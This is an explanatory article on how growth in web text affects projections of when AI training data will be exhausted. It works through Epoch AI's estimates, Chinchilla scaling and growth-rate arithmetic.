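# How much the growth of web text delays the exhaustion of AI training data

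## What it means to run out of training text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of human writing, most of it from the public web. Between 2010 and 2024, developers more than doubled the size of their training datasets each year, on average, and people in the field began to ask when the text would run out. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gave the best-known answer. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 rewrite, they expected a single model to use all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

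People keep adding text to the web. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies web pages into a free archive, the starting point for most open training datasets. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), two weeks of crawling that month collected 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion at addresses it had never visited before. Forecasters treat this growth as a minor factor in when training text will run out. Villalobos and colleagues allowed the total amount of text to grow by 0 to 10 percent a year, and noted that even 20 percent would not change their conclusions much.

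Part of the explanation is that a new address doesn't always hold new human writing. A crawler may reach an old page late, or find it again after it has moved. Software also writes a growing share of the web. TechRadar's *The death of the human web?*, from August 2026, cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. But the larger part of the explanation is that forecasters don't use "running out" in its ordinary sense.

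### Tokens, datasets and epochs

Forecasters count text in tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English it averages about 0.8 words, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,250 tokens. Using one of OpenAI's tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), Villalobos and colleagues measured 4.4 characters per token on web pages and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. This twofold difference is tolerable here because the amount of text that exists is much more uncertain.

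The dataset size, D, is the number of distinct tokens in a training dataset. A model may process more tokens than this during training, since developers often use the same text more than once. One full pass through the dataset is called an epoch. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a first stage of training in which the developers ran about 570 billion distinct tokens through four epochs, for a total of about 2.28 trillion. The dataset size for that stage is about 570 billion tokens. Developers sometimes stop before finishing one epoch. According to Epoch AI's table of models and their training data, Skywork-13B's developers assembled 6 trillion tokens but stopped training after 3.18 trillion, a little over half an epoch.

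Developers do not always make clear which number they are publishing. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion was new text or the start of a second pass. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built mainly for Tamil, is clearer than most because it gives separate counts for the text left in its sources after cleaning, the distinct tokens in the finished dataset, and the tokens used in training, including repeats.

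### How much text there is

The stock, S, is the number of tokens of public, human-written text that exist at a given time. It excludes private messages and AI output. Nobody can count the stock directly, and the 2024 estimates from Villalobos and colleagues differ mainly in how much of the web they include.

| What it covers | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Range (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
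| Common Crawl's archive | 130 | 100 to 260 (95% interval) |
| Indexed web: pages that search engines list | 510 | 130 to 2,100 (95% interval) |
| Whole web, closed platforms included | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 (95% interval) |
| Effective stock, after adjustment for quality and repetition | about 300 | 100 to 1,000 (90% interval) |

The figure for the indexed web is based on an estimate of the size of Google's index. The researchers took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, asked Google how many pages contained each one, and used the counts to estimate the total number of pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They estimated that the average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and the average token is 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published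 median of 510 trillion is somewhat higher because they ran the calculation over whole ranges of values. Most of the uncertainty in the final figure comes from the page count.

The same multiplication reproduces the Common Crawl figure if it starts from the 75 billion distinct addresses the archive held at the time. The archive's headline count was over 250 billion pages, which suggests that it includes many repeat captures of the same address. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) has since put the archive at over 300 billion pages and "likely" more than 100 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the earlier estimate but too loose to test it closely.

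Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. They used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled that amount to the number of internet users in each of the other years and added up the years. The total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, most of whose content search engines cannot reach, so it is better read as an upper limit on public text than as an estimate of it.

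Even the indexed web needs filtering before developers can train on it. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could keep between 10 and 40 percent of web text without making their models much worse. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five to account for the benefit of training on it for repeated epochs. For instance, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling the result gives 306 trillion, close to the effective stock of about 300 trillion reported in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI's summary of the rewritten paper.

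Recent experiments support counting repeated text as some additional data, at least for ordinary web text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) describes tests on models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), trained for one to twelve epochs. On Common Crawl text, four or six epochs gave the lowest error at every size, and twelve still gave lower error than one. On code from GitHub, the best number was closer to three, and twelve epochs did worse than one. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the adjustment for repetition than to its size for frontier models.

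A calculation in the same 2024 paper gives a sense of how hard it would be to enlarge the stock on purpose. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would write 70 trillion words in a year. That is about 88 trillion tokens, or two thirds of Common Crawl before filtering. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What "exhaustion" refers to

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large AI conference that "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). In the same talk, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

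Training a model on a page does not use up the page, so the comparison is misleading in one important respect. Economists call such goods nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without leaving less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built an economic model around this property, with medical records and location histories among their examples. The American Economic Association (2020) wrote in its account of their work that "Data is not an oil field." A developer who has trained a model on the entire public web can train the next one on it too, and so can every competitor. The number of models people train and the total number of tokens those models process do not affect the stock of text.

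Villalobos and colleagues define exhaustion as the point at which one training run would use the whole stock of text, leaving datasets no room to grow. On a graph over time, the curve for the size of the largest training datasets starts far below the curve for the stock but climbs much faster. The exhaustion date is the year in which the two curves meet.

The vertical axis of such a graph usually goes up in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The researchers found that dataset sizes had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 2.4. A stock that grows by a few percent a year is almost a flat line on that axis. Sutskever's remark that the data "is not growing" is literally false, but it describes the graph fairly accurately.

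The effective stock already includes the benefit of repeated epochs. If it is drawn on the same axis as dataset size, then D at the point where the two meet has to mean the amount of fresh text a training run needs, not the number of distinct tokens the developer has. In the example above, the developer would have about 100 trillion distinct tokens and train on them several times to get the equivalent of 300 trillion fresh tokens.

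Progress could continue after the exhaustion date. Villalobos and colleagues pointed out that developers could keep enlarging their models while the dataset stayed the same size. They estimated that this could deliver the same gains as ordinary scaling with up to 100 times more computation before the gains levelled off.

### Why developers want more text

The demand for ever larger datasets comes from a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. A model's error on text, known as its loss, falls in a predictable way as the model and its dataset grow:

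L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B and the two exponents are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The law assumes that training makes a single pass over the dataset, so D is also the dataset's size. The N term shrinks as the model grows, and the D term as the dataset grows. If a developer enlarges only the model, the D term soon accounts for most of the loss that can still be removed, and further enlargement brings little improvement for the extra expense.

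With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the best model for a given C. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for every parameter. The result is known as Chinchilla, after the model they built to demonstrate it, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

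Putting N = D/20 into the budget gives the rule that Villalobos and colleagues used for their projections:

D = √(20C/6)

Compute-optimal dataset size therefore rises with the square root of computation, so a developer with 100 times the computation wants 10 times the text. Demand for text also depends on the supply of chips and electricity, because if computation grows more slowly, datasets should too.

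Other researchers have questioned the Chinchilla results, partly because different ways of analysing the experiments gave inconsistent answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by as much as 15.2 percent. The best ratio stayed at about 20 under all three. The team then deliberately distorted the counts. Changing every count by the same percentage shifted the ratio but kept it steady as computation grew, whereas adding a constant to every count, or skewing large models relative to small ones, made the ratio change as computation grew. The square-root rule depends on the ratio staying steady, and it looks safe against errors as large as any found so far.

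The compute-optimal rule only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It does not include the cost of running the model, which rises with the number of parameters. A company that expects millions of people to use its model may therefore do better to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. Meta's Llama 3-70B had 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter. By the equations above, a compute-optimal model with the same training budget would have had about 230 billion parameters and only 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta used a little over three times as much text to get a model less than a third of the size. At a fixed training budget, multiplying the ratio of tokens to parameters by some factor multiplies the text needed by the square root of that factor.

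Overtraining has become normal among models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that the ratio of training data to active parameters in such models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent ones had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. At a fixed computing budget, 20 times the ratio implies about 4.5 times as much text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, the active ones, on any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 400 training tokens per active parameter but 22 per parameter overall. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the Chinchilla ratio from models that use every parameter on every token, so for designs like DeepSeek's it is a rough guide to how much text is too much.

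## The arithmetic of a slow stock and fast-growing datasets

Four numbers determine the exhaustion date: the stock of text, S; the size of the largest datasets, D; the stock's yearly percentage growth rate, g; and the factor by which dataset size multiplies each year, G.

The calculations below use one example, with inputs from the 2024 projection by Villalobos and colleagues: datasets of 10 trillion tokens, an effective stock of 300 trillion, and dataset growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which makes G about 2.4. Unless a source is named, the results are original calculations from these inputs. They show how the exhaustion date changes with each assumption, and they are not forecasts, because every input is uncertain.

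### From two growth rates to a date

After T years the largest dataset contains D × Gᵀ tokens and the stock contains S × (1 + g)ᵀ. At the exhaustion date the two are equal:

D × Gᵀ = S × (1 + g)ᵀ

Dividing both sides by D and by (1 + g)ᵀ leaves the gap, R = S/D, on the right. The left side is then the factor by which datasets outgrow the stock each year, compounded over T years:

(G / (1 + g))ᵀ = R

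Taking logarithms turns the exponent into a multiplier, and T follows by division:

T × (log G − log(1 + g)) = log R

T = log R / (log G − log(1 + g))

Logarithms to any base give the same answer, but base 10 is convenient because it counts orders of magnitude. In the example, R is 30, or 1.48 orders of magnitude, and datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. If the stock doesn't grow, the wait is 1.48/0.38, or 3.89 years. If the stock grows by 10 percent a year, or 0.04 orders of magnitude, the gap closes by 0.34 orders of magnitude a year and the wait is 4.36 years.

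| Stock growth rate, g | Wait, T (years) | Change in the wait (months) | Stock at the exhaustion date (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 3.67 | −2.6 | 248 |
| 0% | 3.89 | 0 | 300 |
| 3% | 4.02 | +1.6 | 338 |
| 5% | 4.12 | +2.8 | 367 |
| 10% | 4.36 | +5.7 | 455 |
| 20% | 4.91 | +12.3 | 734 |

(The table uses the unrounded growth factor, 10 to the power 0.38. With exactly 2.4, the wait at 5 percent would be 4.11 years.)

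If the stock grows 10 percent a year, people add about 155 trillion tokens to it before the exhaustion date. That is more than 15 times the size of the largest dataset at the start, but it delays the date by less than six months because the largest dataset grows much faster than the stock. The largest dataset grows from 10 trillion tokens to 24 trillion after one year, 58 trillion after two, 138 trillion after three and 331 trillion after four. In the fourth year, it gains 193 trillion tokens, while the stock gains 40 trillion.

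The same totals show how late the shortage would become visible. Datasets in the example double every nine and a half months, so a year before the exhaustion date, the largest would still be less than half the size of the stock. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and natural resources, illustrates this pattern in its first chapter with a French children's riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The lily covers half the pond on the twenty-ninth day.

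### Why growth rates must be compared as logarithms

Percentages are a misleading way to compare two growth rates when one is much larger than the other. In April 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported figures from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, that put the growth of data on the internet at about 7 percent a year and the growth of data used to train AI at 200 percent. At these rates, the growth of the internet offsets 6.2 percent of the growth of datasets, not the 3.5 percent that dividing 7 by 200 suggests.

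Datasets that grow by 200 percent a year triple every year, while a stock that grows by 7 percent a year takes about 16 years to triple. Dividing 200 by 7 gives 29 years, which is too long because growth compounds, with each year's 7 percent applying to a larger total. A year of stock growth therefore offsets about one sixteenth, or 6.2 percent, of a year of dataset growth. Logarithms account for compounding because they turn equal multiplications into equal steps.

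The resulting fraction deserves a symbol of its own:

ρ = log(1 + g) / log G

The ratio ρ is the share of each year's dataset growth that the stock matches in the same year. It also equals the doubling time of datasets divided by the doubling time of the stock. At 10 percent growth the stock doubles in 7.3 years, and the example's datasets double in 0.79 years, so ρ is 0.109. The usual shortcut for doubling times, which *The Limits to Growth* also gives, is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate, but this works well only for small percentages. It gives 7 years for the stock, which is close, but six months for datasets, which grow by 140 percent a year and actually double in nine and a half months.

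Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for T by log G separates the effect of stock growth from everything else:

T = (log R / log G) × 1/(1 − ρ)

The first part is the wait with a constant stock, which is 3.89 years in the example. The second part is the factor by which stock growth lengthens that wait. At 10 percent growth, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.109), or 1.12, so the wait is 12 percent longer.

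This factor comes from adding up a series of waits. Datasets need 3.89 years to reach the original size of the stock. By then the stock has grown by an amount that takes datasets another 0.42 years to make up, which is 3.89 times ρ. The stock grows again during those 0.42 years, which adds another 0.05 years. Each extra wait is ρ times the one before, so the total is 3.89 years multiplied by 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, a series that adds up to 1/(1 − ρ) if ρ is less than 1.

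An exhaustion date depends on how fast datasets grow relative to the stock of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) instead compares 3 percent annual growth in web data with fourfold annual growth in the computation that developers spend on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from bulk text. The comparison supports the paper's point that computation will become plentiful relative to text, but it can't give an exhaustion date because it leaves out dataset size. Under the square-root rule for compute-optimal training, datasets double when computation quadruples. With G = 2 and a gap of 30, the stock lasts 4.91 years if it stays constant and 5.13 years if it grows 3 percent a year.

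### How much growth a given delay requires

The formula also works in reverse. Solving it for g gives the stock growth that would produce any chosen wait:

1 + g = G / R^(1/T)

In the example, the stock must grow 10.5 percent a year to delay exhaustion by half a year beyond the constant-stock date. A delay of one year requires growth of about 20 percent a year, two years about 35 percent, and three years about 46 percent.

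These rates are high because datasets keep growing during a delay. If exhaustion comes a year later, the largest dataset will be 2.4 times bigger by then, so the stock must be too. For a two-year delay, the stock must reach 5.8 times its original size.

The stock would have to grow about 55 percent a year to double the wait from 3.89 years to 7.77. Its growth multiplies the wait by 1/(1 − ρ), which equals 2 when ρ is one half. That happens when 1 + g is the square root of G, which is 1.55 for a dataset growth factor of 2.4. The required growth rate is the same whether datasets start at a thirtieth of the stock or a thousandth.

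Villalobos and colleagues based their remark about 20 percent growth on a similar calculation. Raising the growth rate from 10 to 20 percent for ten years would add 0.4 orders of magnitude to the stock, about as much as datasets had been gaining in a single year. In the example, the same increase delays exhaustion by only 0.55 years, because the stock runs out long before the ten years are up.

Each extra percentage point of growth delays exhaustion slightly more than the last. The first point adds about 16 days, and a point added at 20 percent adds about 22. Only measurement can show whether the web grows at close to 20 percent, but an error of two or three points in the growth rate would move the exhaustion date by no more than about two months.

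### One-off increases in the stock

Developers can also get more text all at once, for example by gaining access to an archive that was closed to them. Suppose this multiplies the stock by m and leaves its growth rate unchanged. The gap becomes m × R, and since log(mR) is log m + log R, the wait grows by:

log m / (log G − log(1 + g))

Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by nine and a half months if the stock is otherwise constant. A tenfold increase delays it by 2.6 years, or by 2.95 years if the stock is also growing by 10 percent a year. Pablo Villalobos gave a similar figure to Nature (2024), saying that a tenfold increase would allow "around three years of scaling".

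The size of the gap doesn't appear in this expression, so a tenfold increase in the stock adds the same number of years whether exhaustion is near or far off. A lasting change in the stock's growth rate has a greater effect the longer the wait, because it accumulates. Over the four years or so of the example, steady growth of 10 percent a year delays exhaustion as much as a single increase of 52 percent at the start. Over several decades, it would be equivalent to a much larger initial increase.

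An error in the estimated size of the stock shifts the exhaustion date in the same way as a one-off change in the stock. Villalobos and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If the stock is constant, it would be exhausted in 2.6 years at the low end and 5.3 years at the high end. That difference is more than five times the delay from raising the stock's growth rate, g, from 0 to 10 percent, so a better estimate of the amount of usable text today would improve the projection far more than a better estimate of its growth rate.

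If m is less than 1, exhaustion comes sooner. Nature reported on an audit of three widely used cleaned datasets, which found that 20 to 33 percent of the best and most-used web content was off limits to crawlers in 2024, up from under 3 percent in 2023. A one-time loss of 20 to 33 percent of the whole stock would bring exhaustion forward by three to five and a half months. Applying the audit's figures to the whole stock probably overstates the loss, because the audit covered only the most sought-after part of the web.

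Two adjustments in the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues can be used to check the formula against a more elaborate model. In the first, developers overtrain their models by a factor of five, which takes √5, or 2.24, times as much text for the same computation. The gap shrinks by that factor, so exhaustion comes 0.92 years earlier according to the formula with a constant stock and 1.03 years earlier with 10 percent growth, compared with one year earlier in the paper.

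The second adjustment adds non-public text. The team estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. With a similar upper estimate for the indexed web, the total could reach 3 quadrillion. If this is treated as a tripling of the stock, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 to 1.4 years, compared with about a year and a half in the paper. One likely reason the paper's figure is higher is that dataset growth can slow towards 2030 in the team's model, which lengthens any delay extending that far.

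*The Limits to Growth* contains an older version of the same calculation, with farmland in place of text. It plots the land needed to feed the world's population against the land available, and each doubling of crop yields delays the point where the curves cross by about 30 years. The population was growing by 2.1 percent a year, so with a constant area of land the formula gives a delay of 33 years, the population's doubling time. The book's figure is lower because its authors assumed that each additional person would take 0.08 hectares out of farming for housing, roads and other uses. The supply therefore shrinks, as it does in the −5 percent row of the table above.

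### Text compared with a resource that people use up

The formula assumes that training on text leaves the text in place. For oil or metal ore the calculation is different, because each year's use reduces what is left. The physicist Al Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derived the time until total consumption equals the original supply. If R is the supply divided by one year's use at the current rate, and k is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, his result is:

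T = ln(1 + k × R) / k

*The Limits to Growth* applies this equation to chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 95 years with use growing by 2.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, reserves five times as large would last 154 years, about 62 percent longer.

The book also considers what would happen if people recycled all their chromium from 1970 onwards. Demand would then exceed supply only when a single year's use was larger than the whole reserve, after 235 years. This case corresponds to text. Putting R = 420, G = 1.026 and g = 0 into the formula for T also gives 235 years.

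Whether the supply is used up or reused changes the exhaustion date by 140 years for chromium but by only about six weeks for text. If each training run destroyed the text it used, and developers began by using 10 trillion tokens a year from a constant stock of 300 trillion, Bartlett's equation would put exhaustion at 3.78 years, compared with 3.89 years with reuse. The dates are close because, when use grows 2.4-fold a year, about 60 percent of all the text ever used is used in the final year, so earlier use makes little difference. Treating data as a fossil fuel, as Sutskever does, would therefore give nearly the right date.

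### Slower dataset growth, and curves that never meet

The calculations so far use a dataset growth factor, G, of 2.4, and the small effect of stock growth depends on that value. The next table keeps the gap at 30 and varies G. Its top row uses 3.7, the yearly growth factor for language datasets on Epoch AI's data trends page.

| Dataset growth factor, G | Wait with a constant stock (years) | Wait with 10% stock growth (years) | Added by stock growth (years) |
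|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 18.7 | 39.1 | 20.4 |

Slower dataset growth increases the delay in two ways. The wait would be longer even with a fixed stock, so the stock has more time to grow. The stock also matches a larger share of each year's dataset growth. That share, ρ, is 11 percent at G = 2.4 and 52 percent at G = 1.2, enough to more than double the wait. The growth of the web therefore has little effect on the date only if datasets keep growing fast. Whether they still do is an empirical question, and the answer affects the date far more than any plausible revision of g.

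If G equals 1 + g, datasets and the stock grow at the same rate, so the largest dataset remains a thirtieth of the stock. The formula's denominator is then zero, and there is no exhaustion date. If G is smaller than 1 + g, the gap widens every year and the formula gives a negative number. Its size is how long ago the curves would have crossed if both trends had also held in the past.

In the standard example, the stock would have to grow by 140 percent a year to keep datasets from catching up with it. If datasets grew by only 20 percent a year, stock growth of 20 percent would be enough. When the two rates are close, a small change in either has a large effect. With datasets growing by 20 percent a year, raising stock growth from 10 to 15 percent lengthens the wait from 39 years to 80. Nobody can know either rate precisely enough, or expect it to hold for long enough, for these figures to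 be of much use as dates. They are better read as a sign that other constraints will matter first.

### A stock that grows by a constant amount

The stock may grow by a similar number of tokens each year rather than by a fixed percentage. This would happen if the number of people online leveled off and each of them kept writing about as much as before. Percentage growth would then slowly fall, and the stock after T years would be S × (1 + gT), where g is the first year's growth rate. The exhaustion date has no simple formula under this assumption, but trying successive values of T finds it quickly.

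Over four years the two assumptions give almost the same answer. A stock that gains 30 trillion tokens every year, 10 percent of its starting size, runs out after 4.30 years, and one that grows by a steady 10 percent a year runs out after 4.36 years, 24 days later. The difference is six days between 15 trillion tokens a year and steady 5 percent growth, and a little over three months between 60 trillion a year and steady 20 percent growth. The differences are small because compounding has little effect in four years. Growth of 10 percent a year raises the stock by 46 percent in that time, and four equal additions raise it by 40 percent.

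Over longer periods the difference is large. With G at 1.2 and the stock's growth starting at 10 percent a year, the wait is 39 years if that growth compounds and 26 years if it doesn't. A constant yearly addition also rules out the possibility that the curves never meet, because datasets that keep growing at a steady percentage rate eventually overtake a stock that rises by equal amounts, however low that rate is.

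For example, the ten million hypothetical typists in the 2024 paper would write 88 trillion tokens a year. If every token were good enough to use and nobody else wrote anything, they would delay exhaustion by about one year. If developers could also triple the value of the new text by training on it repeatedly, the delay would be about two years.

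## Epoch AI's 2022 projection

When Villalobos and colleagues published the first version of their paper in October 2022, the largest training dataset held about 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens. Datasets for language models had been doubling every 15.8 months, so G was about 1.7 instead of the 2.4 in the example above. The median estimate of the total stock was about 370 times the largest dataset, instead of 30 times. Both differences make the growth of the stock matter more. In this projection, that growth delays exhaustion by 1.7 years at the team's central growth rate and by five years at the highest.

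The team made separate projections for what they called high-quality and low-quality text. High-quality text had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, an editor's approval or recommendations from many readers. Low-quality text covered user-generated writing in general.

### Five estimates of the stock

Nobody knew how much low-quality text there was, so the team estimated it in five ways and combined the results. They counted in words.

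| Model | Stock (trillion words) | 90% interval (trillion words) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 | 5.2% |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 | 8.14% |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121 to 1,460 | 8.14% |
| Common Crawl | 96 | 45 to 284 | 16.68% |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52 to 6,530 | none given |
| All five combined | 741 | 69 to 71,300 | 7.15% (6.41 to 17.49%) |

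Each model multiplies a few rough quantities. For the recorded-speech model, Epoch AI assumed that everyone speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that digital devices capture 0.5 to 50 percent of them. For the internet-user model, it assumed that each user produces 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. For popular platforms, it added up speech on YouTube, tweets and blog posts, then assumed that these made up 5 to 40 percent of everything on the internet. For indexed websites, it multiplied tens of billions of pages by 500 to 50,000 words each. It gave no growth rate for this last model because the number of indexed pages had stayed roughly constant.

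The team least trusted the two most theoretical models, which produce the high end of the combined range. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably obtain about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort lasting years, with measures such as recording every text message and phone call. The combined median of 741 trillion words is therefore more than any one developer could expect to collect.

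### A model of how people produce text

The growth rates for internet users and popular platforms are identical because both come from one model. It treats the text people produce in a year as the product of three factors:

text produced = population × share of people online × words per user

The team took population growth from United Nations projections. They fitted an S-shaped curve to historical data on internet use, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. They assumed that output per user stays constant, because it varies with culture, income and place in ways they could not easily measure. The recorded-speech model follows population alone, which gives it a lower growth rate.

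The stock is the sum of all the text from earlier years, so its growth rate is one year's production divided by everything people have produced so far. That rate falls as the total gets larger. The later version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues gives the fitted curve for the share of people online in year y:

share online = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (y − 2016)))

If the population is constant, this curve determines how fast the stock grows. It puts 71 percent of people online in 2022, somewhat above the actual figure of over 60 percent. The stock accumulated by then equals 8.3 years of output at full internet use. Dividing 0.71 by 8.3 gives growth of 8.6 percent a year, close to the team's 8.14 percent. The same calculation gives 6.0 percent in 2030, 2.9 percent in 2050 and 1.2 percent in 2100. The team also expected growth to slow to about 1 percent by 2100.

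The researchers tested the model by fitting a version of it, an exponential curve multiplied by an S-curve, to monthly submissions on Reddit, a large discussion site. It fitted better than either curve alone. The exponential could not reproduce the slowdown in Reddit's growth, and the S-curve levelled off completely. This is modest support for the model, since the test covers one site and submission counts don't distinguish growth in users from growth in writing per user. If output per user is rising, the model underestimates the growth of the stock.

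Common Crawl's rate is twice as high, probably because the archive was young rather than because the web was growing that fast. The team assumed that about half the text in each monthly crawl was new, which would add between 8.3 trillion and 44 trillion words a year. The growth rate of 16.68 percent is almost exactly one sixth, which is how fast an archive grows after six years of equal additions. After six more years, the same yearly addition would amount to growth of only about 8 percent. None of the other models has a rate that could explain the 17.49 percent at the top of the combined range.

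### High-quality text

To see what high-quality text consisted of, Villalobos and colleagues examined three datasets used to train language models. About half of each was user-generated text from the web, with 15 to 20 percent from books, 10 to 20 percent from scientific papers, and smaller shares of code and news. They then estimated how many words existed in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, and scaled up the total by assuming that these three sources made up 30 to 50 percent of all high-quality text. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion.

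Experts write much of the high-quality text for a living, so the team linked its growth to the economy instead of to internet use. Rich countries had spent a fairly steady 2 percent of their income on research for 20 years, and the world economy was growing by about 4 percent a year. The number of scientific papers had grown by about 4.5 percent a year, consistent with that growth. The team used a growth rate of 4 to 5 percent a year for the whole stock of high-quality text.

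They say, however, that ordinary internet users write some of it, including Wikipedia and the filtered web pages. If half the stock grew at 8.14 percent and the other half at 4.5 percent, the overall rate would be about 6.3 percent. With a stock only 4.5 times the size of the largest dataset, the higher rate would delay exhaustion by about six weeks.

### The published dates

The team projected dataset sizes in two ways. One continued the historical trend. The other estimated how much computation developers would have and calculated the compute-optimal dataset size for that amount. The dates below are medians in decimal years, so 2032.4 is about May 2032.

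| Stock | Historical trend (90% interval) | Computation-based (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |

The two methods nearly agree for high-quality text and differ by eight years for low-quality text. Computation was doubling about every six months, and at that pace compute-optimal datasets double every year. But Epoch AI did not expect spending on computation to outgrow the economy for long. It forecast that the doubling time would return to about 20 months, most likely after about eight years, and that datasets would then double only every 40 months. This slowdown would come too late to affect the high-quality dates.

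However, the forecast's median values alone don't produce the exhaustion date of 2040.5. By the square-root rule, they imply datasets of about 320 trillion words in 2030 and 24,000 trillion in 2040. The low-quality stock would reach only about 2,400 trillion words by 2040, and datasets would overtake it around 2033. The 2022 paper has no year-by-year figures for its computation-based projection, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Datasets would have to grow by an average factor of about 1.5 a year to match the stock in 2040.5.

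The team did not expect AI progress to stop on any of these dates. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the paper, gives about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data will significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. The team got this figure by polling some of Epoch AI's staff. They also called it unrealistic to assume that trends in data use will continue and that there will be no major gains in data efficiency.

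### How much the growth rate matters here

The formula from the previous section turns these estimates into waits. The gap is about 370 for low-quality text and 4.5 for high-quality text.

| Stock and growth rate | Wait (years) | Added by stock growth |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality, 0% | 11.2 | none |
| Low-quality, 7.15% | 12.9 | 1.7 years |
| Low-quality, 17.5% | 16.2 | 5.0 years |
| High-quality, 0% | 2.9 | none |
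| High-quality, 4.5% | 3.1 | 3 months |

Growth of 7.15 percent a year in the stock of low-quality text delays its exhaustion by 20 months. The same rate would add only four months in the example where the stock is 30 times the size of the dataset and datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Raising that ratio to 370 increases the delay to seven months, because the stock has more years in which to grow. Also slowing dataset growth to 1.7-fold a year increases the delay to 20 months, partly because the stock's growth then offsets 13 percent of dataset growth each year instead of 8 percent.

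If datasets grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, as the date of 2040.5 implies, growth of 7.15 percent in the stock of text would delay exhaustion by three years.

The five-year delay in the table is probably too high. It combines the median size of all five models with a growth rate that only Common Crawl, the smallest of the five stocks, comes close to. Common Crawl's own size (96 trillion words) and growth rate give a wait of 10.4 years, three of which come from growth. Assuming a constant growth rate also ignores the slowdown that the team expected. Replacing a constant rate of about 8 percent with the declining rates from the S-curve brings exhaustion forward by roughly half a year.

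Uncertainty about the size of the stock still affects the wait until exhaustion much more than uncertainty about its growth rate. At 7.15 percent growth, the wait is 7.7 years for the low end of the combined estimate and 22.9 years for the high end, a difference of about 15 years. Going from the lowest to the highest growth rate in the team's range changes the wait by three and a half years.

### Why the formula gives later dates

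With a starting date of October 2022, the formula gives exhaustion dates of 2035.7 for low-quality text and 2025.9 for high-quality text. The published medians for the historical trend are 3.3 and 1.4 years earlier, respectively. Villalobos and colleagues give no starting date for their projection, and nothing in the paper explains the difference.

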